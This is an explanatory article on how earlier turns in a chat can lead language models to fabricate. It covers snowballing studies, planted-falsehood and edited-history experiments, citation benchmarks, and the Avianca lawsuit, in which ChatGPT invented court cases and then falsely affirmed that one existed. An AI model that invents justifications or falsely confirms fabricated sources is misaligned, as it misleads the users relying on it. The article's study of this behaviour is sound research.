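# How earlier turns in a chat can lead a language model to state falsehoods

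## How a chat session reaches the model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions using a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. These models sometimes state a specific falsehood as fact, such as by citing a book that nobody wrote or quoting a speech that never took place. Such a statement is a fabrication, called a "hallucination" in many papers. How often a model fabricates can depend on the conversation so far. Late in a long chat, a chatbot may give a false answer to a question it would have answered correctly, or declined to answer, in a new chat.

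Researchers have proposed three explanations for these falsehoods. The falsehood may follow from the model's own earlier answers, it may come from something the user said earlier, or the model may never have had the knowledge, in which case the conversation raised the topic but did not cause the error. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the model receives when a user sends a message. A session is one conversation, from the first message until the user opens a new chat. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, and the transcript is the text of all earlier turns. A fresh start is the same question asked as the first message of a new session.

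### Probabilities and draws

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07 (these numbers are invented). The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer design behind today's chat models, describes the same loop, in which the model takes the tokens it has already generated as additional input at each step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. The loop has no step for deleting a token, so if the model produces "Sydney", it can only correct the error in later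 text.

Tokens are usually picked partly at random. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples users happen to get, and notes that the rule for choosing tokens trades variety against predictability. A common setting called temperature controls this tradeoff. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Two candidates at 0.8 and 0.2 therefore become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 when T is 0.5. At higher temperatures, the less likely candidate comes up more often. An unchanged model asked the same question ten times may answer correctly nine times and incorrectly once.

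The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Ordinary use doesn't change these weights, so anything a chatbot appears to learn during a conversation must reach it some other way.

### The transcript goes in again at every turn

Earlier turns in a chat reach the model as text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation with each request. OpenAI also describes its text-generation requests as independent and stateless. Both companies will also store a conversation on their servers so that the programmer doesn't have to send it again, but the model still works from the earlier text. When a programmer links a new request to a stored response, OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens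 in the chain.

Servers cache some intermediate results of the computation, but the cache holds no private record of the chat. As Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, the tokens and the fixed weights completely determine the cached values, so the cache contains no information that is missing from the text. If a chatbot says it has "thought of a number" but no token records the number, it has not actually chosen one.

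The two researchers tried this on ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026, with a game in which one player hides a five-digit number and scores the other's guesses. In all five games the assistant claimed to have chosen a number, but by the end no five-digit number fit all its scores. In one game its first six answers left exactly one possibility, 73685, but when the researchers guessed it, the assistant scored the guess as having two digits right. When asked at the end to reveal its number, it named one that contradicted most of its scores in four games and said it had forgotten in the fifth. Five games on one account make a small sample, but a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) predicts this result. Suppose the board in a game of Hangman shows _AT, and both CAT and BAT fit every answer so far. If the player guesses C, the correct answer is yes for CAT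 and no for BAT. The visible history is the same in both cases, so the model assigns the same probabilities, which cannot be right for both words.

One can write all this in a line. Let u1 be the user's first message and r1 the reply to it, and so on. The reply at turn t is a draw from

p(reply | u1, r1, …, u(t−1), r(t−1), ut)

where the bar means "given". In front of u1 stands the system prompt, standing instructions from the company or programmer that the user normally does not see; the formula omits it because it usually stays the same throughout a session.

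The model receives its own earlier replies as input, along with the user's messages. Nothing in that input shows whether a reply such as r1 is true or false. The reply may not even come from the model, since Anthropic's guide points out that programmers may supply "synthetic assistant messages", which they write themselves. However, the software labels each message with a role, and developers train models to treat the roles differently. OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page for programmers, ranks system instructions above the user's and says that messages in the assistant role are "presumed to have been generated by the model". A false answer in that role therefore enters the next computation as something the model said, which makes snowballing possible, the production of further falsehoods that fit an earlier one.

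It also lets researchers run edited-history experiments. They change only the earlier turns, for instance by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, keep the final question the same, and compare the model's answers.

### How an early token affects a late one

Attention connects distant parts of the text. For each position, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys for that position and every earlier one, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the corresponding values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. A mask blocks later positions. Large models run attention many times, in parallel units called heads and in successive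 layers.

An attention layer links any two positions in a text directly, whereas in older recurrent networks, information from the start had to pass through every intermediate step to reach the end. A remark in the second turn of a chat can therefore affect the answer in the fortieth. Whether it does depends on the attention weights the model computes for that text.

Attention makes in-context learning possible, which means a model can adapt to a task from instructions or examples in its input without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a few worked examples in the prompt could often replace further training for OpenAI's GPT-3. They left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognizes a pattern from its training.

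Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this process through three small models. They gave the models a dozen sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "foo" after a pleasant sentence and "bar" after an unpleasant one. The models then labeled a new sentence correctly. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers add the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, some ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the examples flipped the answer. In one set of prompts, replacing a single example sentence with one of the opposite class cut the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, while replacing it with another of the same class changed them by less than a tenth. The circuit only covers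 sorting into two classes, which is very different from open conversation, but it shows that a model can adopt an arbitrary pairing from its input.

Models differ in what they take from the examples. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models preferred an answer copied from a nearby example or the answer that followed from the rule in the prompt. About a third preferred the copied answer.

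Chat depends on both attention and in-context learning. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asks for code that groups data by a method called UMAP and three turns later writes "use t-SNE instead". That request would be useless without the earlier messages. About 36 percent of the later messages in the paper's data could stand alone, but a chatbot without the transcript would fail at many follow-ups. In the same example, however, the model carried a setting from its UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it caused a bug. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

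### What else enters the condition

The formula assumes that the whole transcript fits in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting both the input and the new reply. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists up to a million tokens for the company's recent models. When a session outgrows the window, the software may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. The model then conditions on a shortened history, though the user may still see the original turns in the chat.

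Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate working before the answer, and the user may never read it. Products differ in whether they include the working from one turn in the model's input at the next. Anthropic's interface removes it for older Claude models and keeps it by default for most newer ones, while OpenAI lets programmers retain it for models that support this. Where the software keeps the working, the r in the formula includes both the working and the visible reply, so a mistaken assumption in the working can influence later replies even if the user never saw it.

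Memory features carry text from one session to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Claude saves topics as the user chats and carries them into new conversations, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the feature as on by default for individual plans. Here too, the model's weights stay fixed, and the software selects stored text and adds it to the model's input.

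People can misjudge whether a model has access to their earlier chats. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who referred to earlier sessions that the model had no access to; in at least one case, the model appeared to respond as if it had access. People can also wrongly assume that a new chat excludes their history when memory is on. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that a user's stored history can distort answers to factual questions, most of all when the question resembles the user's past topics but the history does not contain the answer. To start a chat without that history, a ChatGPT user can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", and a Claude user can pause memory.

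### Priming, and how to test for it

Priming is a comparison between two probabilities. Earlier turns prime a false answer when

P(false answer | transcript, question) > P(false answer | question)

with the model, system prompt and settings the same on both sides. The question has to make sense alone, so "and when was that?" will not do. The inequality leaves open which part of the transcript raises the probability, and by what route. If both sides are high and equal, the model fabricates about this question wherever it comes up, and the conversation is not to blame.

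Anecdotes cannot establish that earlier turns make a model more likely to err. For example, a user who has spent an hour discussing bridges might ask when a certain footbridge opened and be told 1911, then ask again in a new chat and get the correct year, 1894. If the model gets this date wrong 30 percent of the time in either setting, a wrong answer in the long chat followed by a right one in the new chat will occur with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or about one time in five, without any priming. The reverse order is just as likely, but a user who gets the right answer first has little reason to open a new chat and check.

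An experimenter can test whether earlier turns make false replies more likely by sampling many replies to the same question. The experimenter saves the transcript up to the question and draws, say, a hundred separate replies from that point, then a hundred more by asking the question in a new chat. The replies must be separate because, if the question were repeated within one chat, each answer would join the transcript for the next. If 55 replies are false with the transcript and 30 without it, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten replies on each side, a difference of six false replies to three could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error would be around 40 points.

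Even a hundred draws cover only one question after one transcript, so a general claim needs many questions, each tried both ways. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested models this way on 48 math problems, each revealed piece by piece over several turns. The models answered each problem once with the full transcript and once with only the user's messages. If a model's earlier replies make no difference, the problems it gets right in only one condition should split about evenly between the two. Mistral-7B solved 16 problems only without its earlier replies and two only with them. This is not a test of priming as defined above, because Şenol measured success at arithmetic and kept the user's earlier messages in both conditions. The same design could test priming if it measured fabrications and used a fresh start as the second condition.

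"Priming" has a different meaning in psychology, where a first stimulus changes how a person responds to a later one, often without the person noticing. For example, people recognize "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". The usual explanation is that the first word leaves a trace in memory, which fades. A chat model has no such trace between turns, because it receives the earlier words again each time, and comparing its probabilities with and without those words doesn't show whether it is aware of their effect. Researchers can also test a model on the same question with and without the earlier turns as many times as they like, which they can't do with a person who has already read "doctor".

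## The view that a model is bound by its own earlier answers

One explanation for a false answer late in a chat is that the model's earlier errors in the transcript make further errors more likely. The argument starts from how developers train language models, and its best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 supported its wrong answers with claims that it rejected in a separate session.

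### Why one false answer could lead to more

A language model gets most of its training by predicting text that people wrote. At each position, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next, given the tokens before it, whether or not the text is true. If the first nine answers on a quiz sheet are wrong, the tenth is probably wrong too. A model that predicts such sheets well will therefore give a wrong tenth answer a high probability, even if it would answer the same question correctly in another context.

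A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model learned from two kinds of text. Careful text makes up 95 percent of the total, and 2 percent of its answers are false. Unreliable text makes up the other 5 percent, and 60 percent of its answers are false. At the start of a text, the chance that the first answer is false is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.049

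If that answer does turn out to be false, the text is probably unreliable. Unreliable text contributes 0.03 of the 0.049, so the chance that this text is unreliable has risen from 0.05 to 0.03/0.049, or about 0.612. The chance that the next answer is false is now

0.612 × 0.6 + 0.388 × 0.02 ≈ 0.375

The same step, repeated for other histories, gives the rest of this table.

| Answers so far | Chance that the text is unreliable | Chance that the next answer is false |
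|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| One false | 0.61 | 0.375 |
| Two false | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| One false, one right | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| One false, three right | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The chance of a false answer levels off at 0.6, the error rate of unreliable text, and right answers bring it back down. The order of the answers makes no difference. If the training text really did divide this way, a model that predicted it well would have to produce probabilities close to these, even though no one programs the arithmetic into it. Developers then train chat models further on example conversations and ratings of replies. That training could weaken or strengthen the effect, so the size of the effect in any given model has to be measured by experiment.

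The calculation only covers how often answers are false, but a false statement also restricts what can sensibly follow it. After "No, 9677 is not a prime number", a coherent explanation would give a factor other than 1 and 9677. Since 9677 is prime, any such factor the model gives will be wrong.

### False reasons for false answers

The number 9677 comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), the study that gave snowballing its name. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions and put them to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. In the first set, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. In the third, they listed twelve one-way flights among cities named by letters and asked whether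 a traveler could get from one city to another.

The researchers expected the models to do badly if they answered before working anything out. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, and testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes a chain of steps. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, large enough versions of these problems cannot be solved with the computation done for a single token. Yet GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.7 percent of the time and ChatGPT 98.4 percent of the time, so the explanation had to follow from an answer already given.

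ChatGPT averaged 39.9 percent correct over the three sets and GPT-4 only 16.6 percent. Every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked the same model about the supporting claim alone, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its false supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. In the version published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues added Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which rejected 94 percent.

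These rejections are the best evidence for the view. If GPT-4 had lacked the information that 13 does not divide 9677, it should have done no better when asked directly. The researchers suggest that the models favor consistency with their first word over accuracy, and they attribute this to the training text. People correct their drafting mistakes before publishing, so that text rarely shows a writer noticing and retracting an error. A model is also trained to continue human writing but in use continues its own, which may contain errors unlike any in the training text.

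Telling the models to reason first, by ending the question with "Let's think step by step", cut wrong answers from 60 to 9 percent for ChatGPT and from 83 to 4 percent for GPT-4, and both models got every senator question right. But some of the remaining errors snowballed. In one reply, ChatGPT stated that three flights left a city when there were two, then invented the third flight. In 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers, GPT-4 had relied on a claim that it rejected in a new session.

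The added instruction did not work for every model or question. LLaMA-2-70B was wrong an average of 67 percent of the time with or without it. Zhang and colleagues also wrote harder versions that combined three problems in one question. On these, GPT-3.5 was wrong 60 percent of the time and GPT-4 57 percent, even with the instruction. Changing the temperature made little difference on the original questions.

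A simpler reading of the step-by-step results is that a model does better at arithmetic when it works through the steps before answering. The results show that answering too early causes many of the wrong verdicts. The main evidence that a wrong verdict then causes the false claims after it is that the model rejects those claims in new sessions, and the way the researchers collected these rejections has a weakness.

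### Could the models just have a habit of saying no?

Every question within a set has the same right answer, which is yes for the primes and no for the senators and flights. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a wrong answer then has to come with a specific claim that they can check, such as a factor or a flight. But it also makes a model's score on a set depend heavily on whether the model tends to answer yes or no. Random guessing would get 50 percent right, so GPT-4's 16.6 percent reflects a systematic tendency toward the wrong answer. For the primes, answering no is a reasonable guess, since only about 11 percent of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. A set that also included composite numbers would have better measured how well the models can tell them from primes.

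The checking questions have a similar problem. They ask about false claims, so the right answer is nearly always no, and a model that always said no would appear to recognize all its mistakes. The obvious control is to ask about true claims as well, such as real factors of other numbers and flights that are on the list. If GPT-4 rejected 92 percent of false factors but also rejected 90 percent of real ones, its rejections would be almost no evidence of what it knew. Zhang and colleagues report no such control, and the 2024 version does not add one.

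A tendency to answer "no" could explain much of the result on the prime numbers, because "no" is the wrong answer to the first question and the right answer to the check. Zhang and colleagues reran the test in March 2024, after OpenAI had updated both models.

| Model | Said the prime was not prime | Rejected its own false factors when asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 67.8% | 36.9% |
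| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 94.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 98.8% | 96.8% |

A program that answered every question with "no" would score 100 percent in both columns, and by March 2024 both models came close. But the early GPT-3.5 accepted nearly two thirds of its false factors when asked about them directly in a new session, so those answers gave no evidence that it knew the factors were false.

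The other two sets are harder to explain this way, because a model that always said no would have answered every senator and flight question correctly. GPT-4 instead said yes to 87 percent of the senator questions and 88 percent of the flight questions, then rejected its supporting claims in 74 and 94 percent of those cases, respectively. The senator check also includes a question whose correct answer can be yes. In one example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In new sessions, it correctly confirmed that Hale represented New Hampshire and correctly denied that he had studied at Pennsylvania. A model could still have a narrower habit of saying yes when asked whether something exists and no when asked to confirm a detail. Control questions with true details would show how much of the 87 percent is due to that habit.

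The study gives good evidence that these models contradicted themselves between sessions, but weaker evidence about how much they knew. It also covers errors within a single reply. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a milder form of the same pattern in longer replies, where one fabricated claim makes the next 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely, with the higher ratios in larger models. Chat adds a break between replies, a new message from the user and a label on each message, any of which could change the effect.

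### Ten wrong answers in a row

*Research Report*, a blog post, describes an experiment on GPT-3.5. It tested for what the blogger calls an incorrectness cascade, in which wrong answers in the transcript lead to more wrong answers. The questions were very easy and gave two options, as in "Apples are (red/blue)", and the model had to reply with a single word. Before the final question, the blogger inserted zero to ten other questions, each with a wrong answer already filled in. The model then answered the final question, usually 100 times for each number of earlier errors, with a new random selection of questions each time. The blogger repeated the experiment with ten versions of the system prompt. One told the model that it always answers correctly, another that it always answers incorrectly, and others that it had an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000.

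The first results went against the idea. Even after ten wrong answers in a row, GPT-3.5 was wrong at most 14 percent of the time, unless the system prompt told it to answer incorrectly. The author concluded that any effect was too small to produce a cascade and that the model tended to return to the truth.

That conclusion rested on a programming error. *I was wrong simulator theory is real*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, explains that the program had labeled the earlier wrong answers as system messages instead of assistant messages, the label for the model's own replies. Correcting the labels reversed the result. Under most of the system prompts, one or two wrong answers still made little difference, but each one after that added about 7 percentage points to the error rate, which reached about 70 percent after ten. Telling the model that it always answers correctly did not prevent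 this. When the system prompt told it to match the accuracy of its previous answers, it was wrong more than 90 percent of the time after four wrong answers.

The mistake turned the study into an unplanned edited-history experiment, because both runs used the same kind of wrong answers but changed who appeared to have written them. GPT-3.5 mostly ignored a series of falsehoods labeled as system messages, but copied the pattern when they were labeled as its own. We would expect this result if a model is bound by its earlier answers, and it would be hard to explain if false text had the same effect whatever its source.

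The two-kinds calculation does not fit the gradual rise in GPT-3.5's error rate very well. With the invented numbers above, each false answer multiplies the odds that the text is unreliable by 0.6/0.02, or 30. A smaller starting chance of unreliable text would delay the rise, but once it began, it should take only two or three answers, whereas GPT-3.5's error rate rose over about eight. Some of this difference may come from averaging over many selections of questions, if the error rate jumps sharply at a different point in each.

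Another, less worrying explanation for the wrong answers is that GPT-3.5 picked up an implied instruction to choose the wrong word, much as models learn an arbitrary labeling from a few examples. A person who saw ten questions like these, all answered wrongly, would probably also take it for a game and play along. The author accepts that the corrected data fit several theories. The one in the follow-up's title, simulator theory, holds that a language model works out what sort of character is speaking in a text and continues in that character. Simulator theory predicts the rise in errors, but so does simple pattern copying.

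Newer models also do worse after wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) covers ten models, including some leading commercial ones, and reports that wrong answers in the context led to mistakes on problems the models could otherwise solve. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers grew, even when the researchers drew those answers at random from the possible ones. Random errors have no shared theme for the model to stay consistent with, so these results suggest a general effect of error-filled text. The researchers predict that a model's own mistakes will do more damage than random ones.

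### False citations over three turns

Planted errors show what can happen, but researchers have to let a conversation continue to see what happens when a model makes its own errors. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that does this with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, a second model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

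An automated judge then selects up to five claims from each reply in the three citation subjects, searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source does not exist, the citation has wrong details, or the source does not fully support what the model wrote. This is stricter than checking only for fabricated sources, because a claim also fails if it slightly overstates what a real paper found. When two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand, the judge agreed with them 97 percent of the time on whether the source was real and 88 percent of the time on whether it supported the claim. For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist, and fails the whole reply if it finds one.

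In law, research and medicine, failure rates rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, an effect that Sinha and colleagues had named self-conditioning in 2025. As evidence, Fan's group counted how many false references from the first turn reappeared later. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 false references, or about 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4 percent, and the other models repeated between 3.7 and 12.5 percent.

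These repeats are weaker evidence than they look, because a follow-up question stays on the same subject, and a model that invents a certain paper in the first turn might invent it again in a new chat if asked something similar. In that case, the false reference comes from the model's training rather than the transcript. Also, at least four in five of the false references were never repeated. If earlier errors do cause most of the rise, they must do it mainly by encouraging new false references, which is harder to demonstrate.

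In programming, by contrast, the models failed less often in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations tend to narrow. A user starts by asking for a whole program and then asks about one function or one slow query, which leaves the model less room to invent things. The scoring probably adds to this, because a single error fails the whole reply, and a short reply that fixes one function has fewer chances for error than a long one.

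That explanation also weakens the case for self-conditioning in the other subjects. If a change in the questions can lower error rates in programming, it can also raise them in law. A follow-up about a legal case may ask for a detail of the ruling that few websites discuss, and a model could get this wrong even if its earlier replies were accurate. In a separate short-answer test, the researchers found that models often guess about obscure items. Separating the two causes would require comparing the third turn with the same question asked in a new chat, or removing only the model's replies, as Şenol did with math problems. HalluHard's main results show that fabrication grows over a conversation in three subjects, but they include neither comparison and so don't establish the cause.

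Larger models failed less often on the benchmark. Averaged over all four subjects, GPT-5-nano failed 85 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 76 percent and GPT-5 72 percent. The newer GPT-5.2 failed 59 percent of the time. Among Claude models, the failure rate fell from 80 percent for the small Haiku 4.5 to 60 percent for Opus 4.5.

Reasoning before answering usually reduced failures, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed 46 percent of the time with no reasoning, 29 percent at the low setting, 34 percent at medium and 26 percent at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 percent at every setting. Over all four subjects, DeepSeek's reasoning model failed 77 percent of the time and its ordinary model 76 percent. Models that reason at greater length also tend to write longer replies with more references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

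Web search made the largest difference. It cut the average failure rate of Opus 4.5 from 60 to 30 percent and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 54 to 38 percent. On the research questions, the share of claims with nonexistent or wrongly described sources fell from 39 to 7 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 28 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the models often misreported the content of their sources. The cited source did not support 30 percent of the claims by Opus 4.5 and 52 percent of those by GPT-5.2. In programming, the failure rate of Opus 4.5 rose from 26 to 29 percent with search.

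### One planted falsehood in newer models

HalluHard tested models released between August and December 2025, which their makers have since replaced. One later experiment addresses the question directly, and its results are very different. In June and July 2026, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues tested three small commercial models in 15-turn conversations (*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, 2026). The first four turns established a true fact. The researchers then replaced the model's fourth reply with a confident false claim, and the user's next message attributed the claim to the model. Another model judged whether each later reply affirmed the falsehood or built on it.

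The models rarely accepted a falsehood that appeared in their own earlier answers. GPT-5.4 Mini did so in none of 1,100 later turns, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 0.1 percent and GLM-4.5-Air in 2.5 percent. When the same falsehoods appeared in the user's message, in a block that looked like an official search result, Gemini accepted them in 68 percent of turns and GLM in 16 percent, while GPT-5.4 Mini still never did. GPT-3.5 had shown the opposite pattern in the cascade experiment, where falsehoods affected it far more when they were labeled as its own than when they were labeled as the system's.

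Two features of the design made it easy for the models to resist the influence of the false reply. First, the experiment used only ten facts, half of them as familiar as 1 + 1 = 2 or the capital of Japan, so the models had strong knowledge to set against a single false reply. People worry more about fabrications on subjects that the model barely knows. Second, three true replies stayed in the transcript beside the false one. Even under the two-kinds calculation, the chance that the next answer is false after that history is only 0.08, compared with 0.59 after two false answers and no true ones. The experiment shows that a single false reply does not bind these models on simple facts, but it does not test the effect of a long run of errors.

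*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in a test with pictures. The test used 4,992 six-turn conversations about photographs. In the third turn of each, the user asked a misleading question that introduced a false detail, such as a leopard where the picture shows a cheetah. Accuracy dropped sharply from the third turn to the fifth, then recovered in the sixth, when the user told the model to look closely at the image again. The models evidently could still read the picture but had been relying on the conversation instead. Because the false detail came from the user, the drop cannot be attributed to the model's own replies alone.

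How long a reply the model is allowed to give also seems to matter. Giovanny and colleagues also tested the full-size GPT-5.4 with a history of only two turns and an instruction to give only the answer. After a false statement that 1 + 1 = 1, the probability of the correct token "2" fell from nearly 1 to about 0.44, and the model answered "1". The probabilities barely changed for the chemical formula for water, the first US president and the capital of Japan. The cascade experiment on GPT-3.5 also allowed only one word. Under that limit, a model can only repeat an earlier error or contradict it without comment, whereas in a longer reply it can point out the error, and the correction then becomes part of the transcript too.

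## The view that the user's earlier words plant the falsehood

A user's question introduced the false leopard in Jiang and colleagues' picture test. People often make mistakes in what they tell a chatbot, so another explanation for a chatbot's falsehoods is that they come from the user's words.

The user's earlier words can lead the model to state a falsehood in at least three ways. Suppose a little-known engineer designed a footbridge. If the user has been talking about Thomas Telford, a famous bridge builder, the model may credit Telford by association, because his name is already in the text. If the user asks why Telford built the bridge in iron, the question contains a false premise, and the model may invent a reason. If the user says "I'm fairly sure it was Telford", the model may agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user believes or wants to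 hear.

These three explanations need different tests. Association should have an effect even if the user denies the claim or has no opinion about it. A false premise doesn't require the user to state an opinion, only to ask a question or make a request that makes no sense unless the premise is true. Sycophancy should depend on who holds the belief, so its effect should weaken when the same wrong answer comes from someone other than the user.

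### Words that bring up related words

An early demonstration of association used BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave it sentences such as "Birds can ___". BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 61 percent and "talk" about 6 percent. When the researchers put "Talk?" in front of the sentence, "talk" rose to 82 percent and "fly" fell to 8 percent.

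The researchers used only sentences that BERT had completed correctly without the extra word. They tried four kinds of addition, and this table gives the share of sentences BERT then got wrong.

| Added text | Example before "Munich is located in ___" | 386 birthplaces | 7,034 Wikidata facts | 146 common-sense facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 12% | 22% | 52% |
| The right answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 45% | 48% | 60% |
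| A wrong answer that BERT already ranked high | Prussia? | 99.5% | 60% | 83% |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? "This is great." … | 98% | 41% | 71% |

The added word caused the most errors when BERT already gave it a high probability as an answer. Inserting twenty sentences of small talk after the word removed only part of the effect, so a misleading word could still cause errors several turns later in a chat. But BERT is a weak stand-in for a chatbot, because it had to fill the blank and had no option to answer "I don't know." "Talk?" also looks like a suggested answer, so word association may not explain all of the errors.

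Kassner and Schütze also found that BERT often ignored the word "not". It completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". If a chat model had the same weakness, a user could make a false answer more likely by denying it.

In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, for example, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, a description of a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits the description, but the model produced Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" even more likely, though this detail is no reason to think he is the singer. Elton John wrote songs for that film, so his name and its title often occur together.

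Sun and colleagues measure an association by how much a piece of the input changes the chance of a piece of the output:

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(output contains o | input contains s) / P(output contains o) ]

Here s is a sequence of tokens, possibly with other words between them. A value of zero means s makes no difference to o. If the pieces of the input act independently, their values add up, so their effects on the probability multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Elton John" and "Elvis Crespo" each start with a 1 percent chance. "New York" multiplies Crespo's chance by 15, and "successful singer" multiplies John's by 6, so Crespo leads by 15 percent to 6. If "Lion King" then multiplies John's chance by 4, he reaches 24 percent and the model will usually give the wrong name.

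The independence assumption is strong, since words often matter in combination, and Sun and colleagues offer this part of their account as an intuitive picture rather than a proof. They also extend the account to false premises and to snowballing, arguing that each repetition of a wrong answer strengthens the association with it. However, association between the words of the answers cannot explain why the label on them mattered so much in the cascade experiment on GPT-3.5. One could count the label as part of the trigger, but such a flexible account would be hard to refute.

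### Requests for things that do not exist

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca answered that he had missed the two-year time limit under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for support for the argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed what happened from the chat history.

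Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT described the law in general terms, said that the answer depended on the country, and then stated that bankruptcy does pause it. It cited no cases. Schwartz next asked for supporting case law, then for "specific holdings in federal cases", and then wrote "show me more cases". Each request presupposed that such cases existed. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

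Six of the decisions that Schwartz's firm cited to the court did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges and used another case's docket number. It started as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had refused to let him board an overbooked flight. It also cited several other nonexistent decisions. Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

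When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave the court conflicting accounts of when he asked. In a May 2023 affidavit, he suggested that this answer had misled him before he filed the papers. In June, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

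A false premise explains much of this case, but the model's own answers may also have contributed. ChatGPT had already stated the legal claim when it began inventing cases to support it, much as GPT-4 invented factors to support a wrong answer in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Several of the requests contained the false premise themselves, so they might have produced fake cases even in a new chat, which would not be priming. To test for priming, an experimenter could ask whether any US court has accepted Schwartz's argument, once after his requests and once in a new chat.

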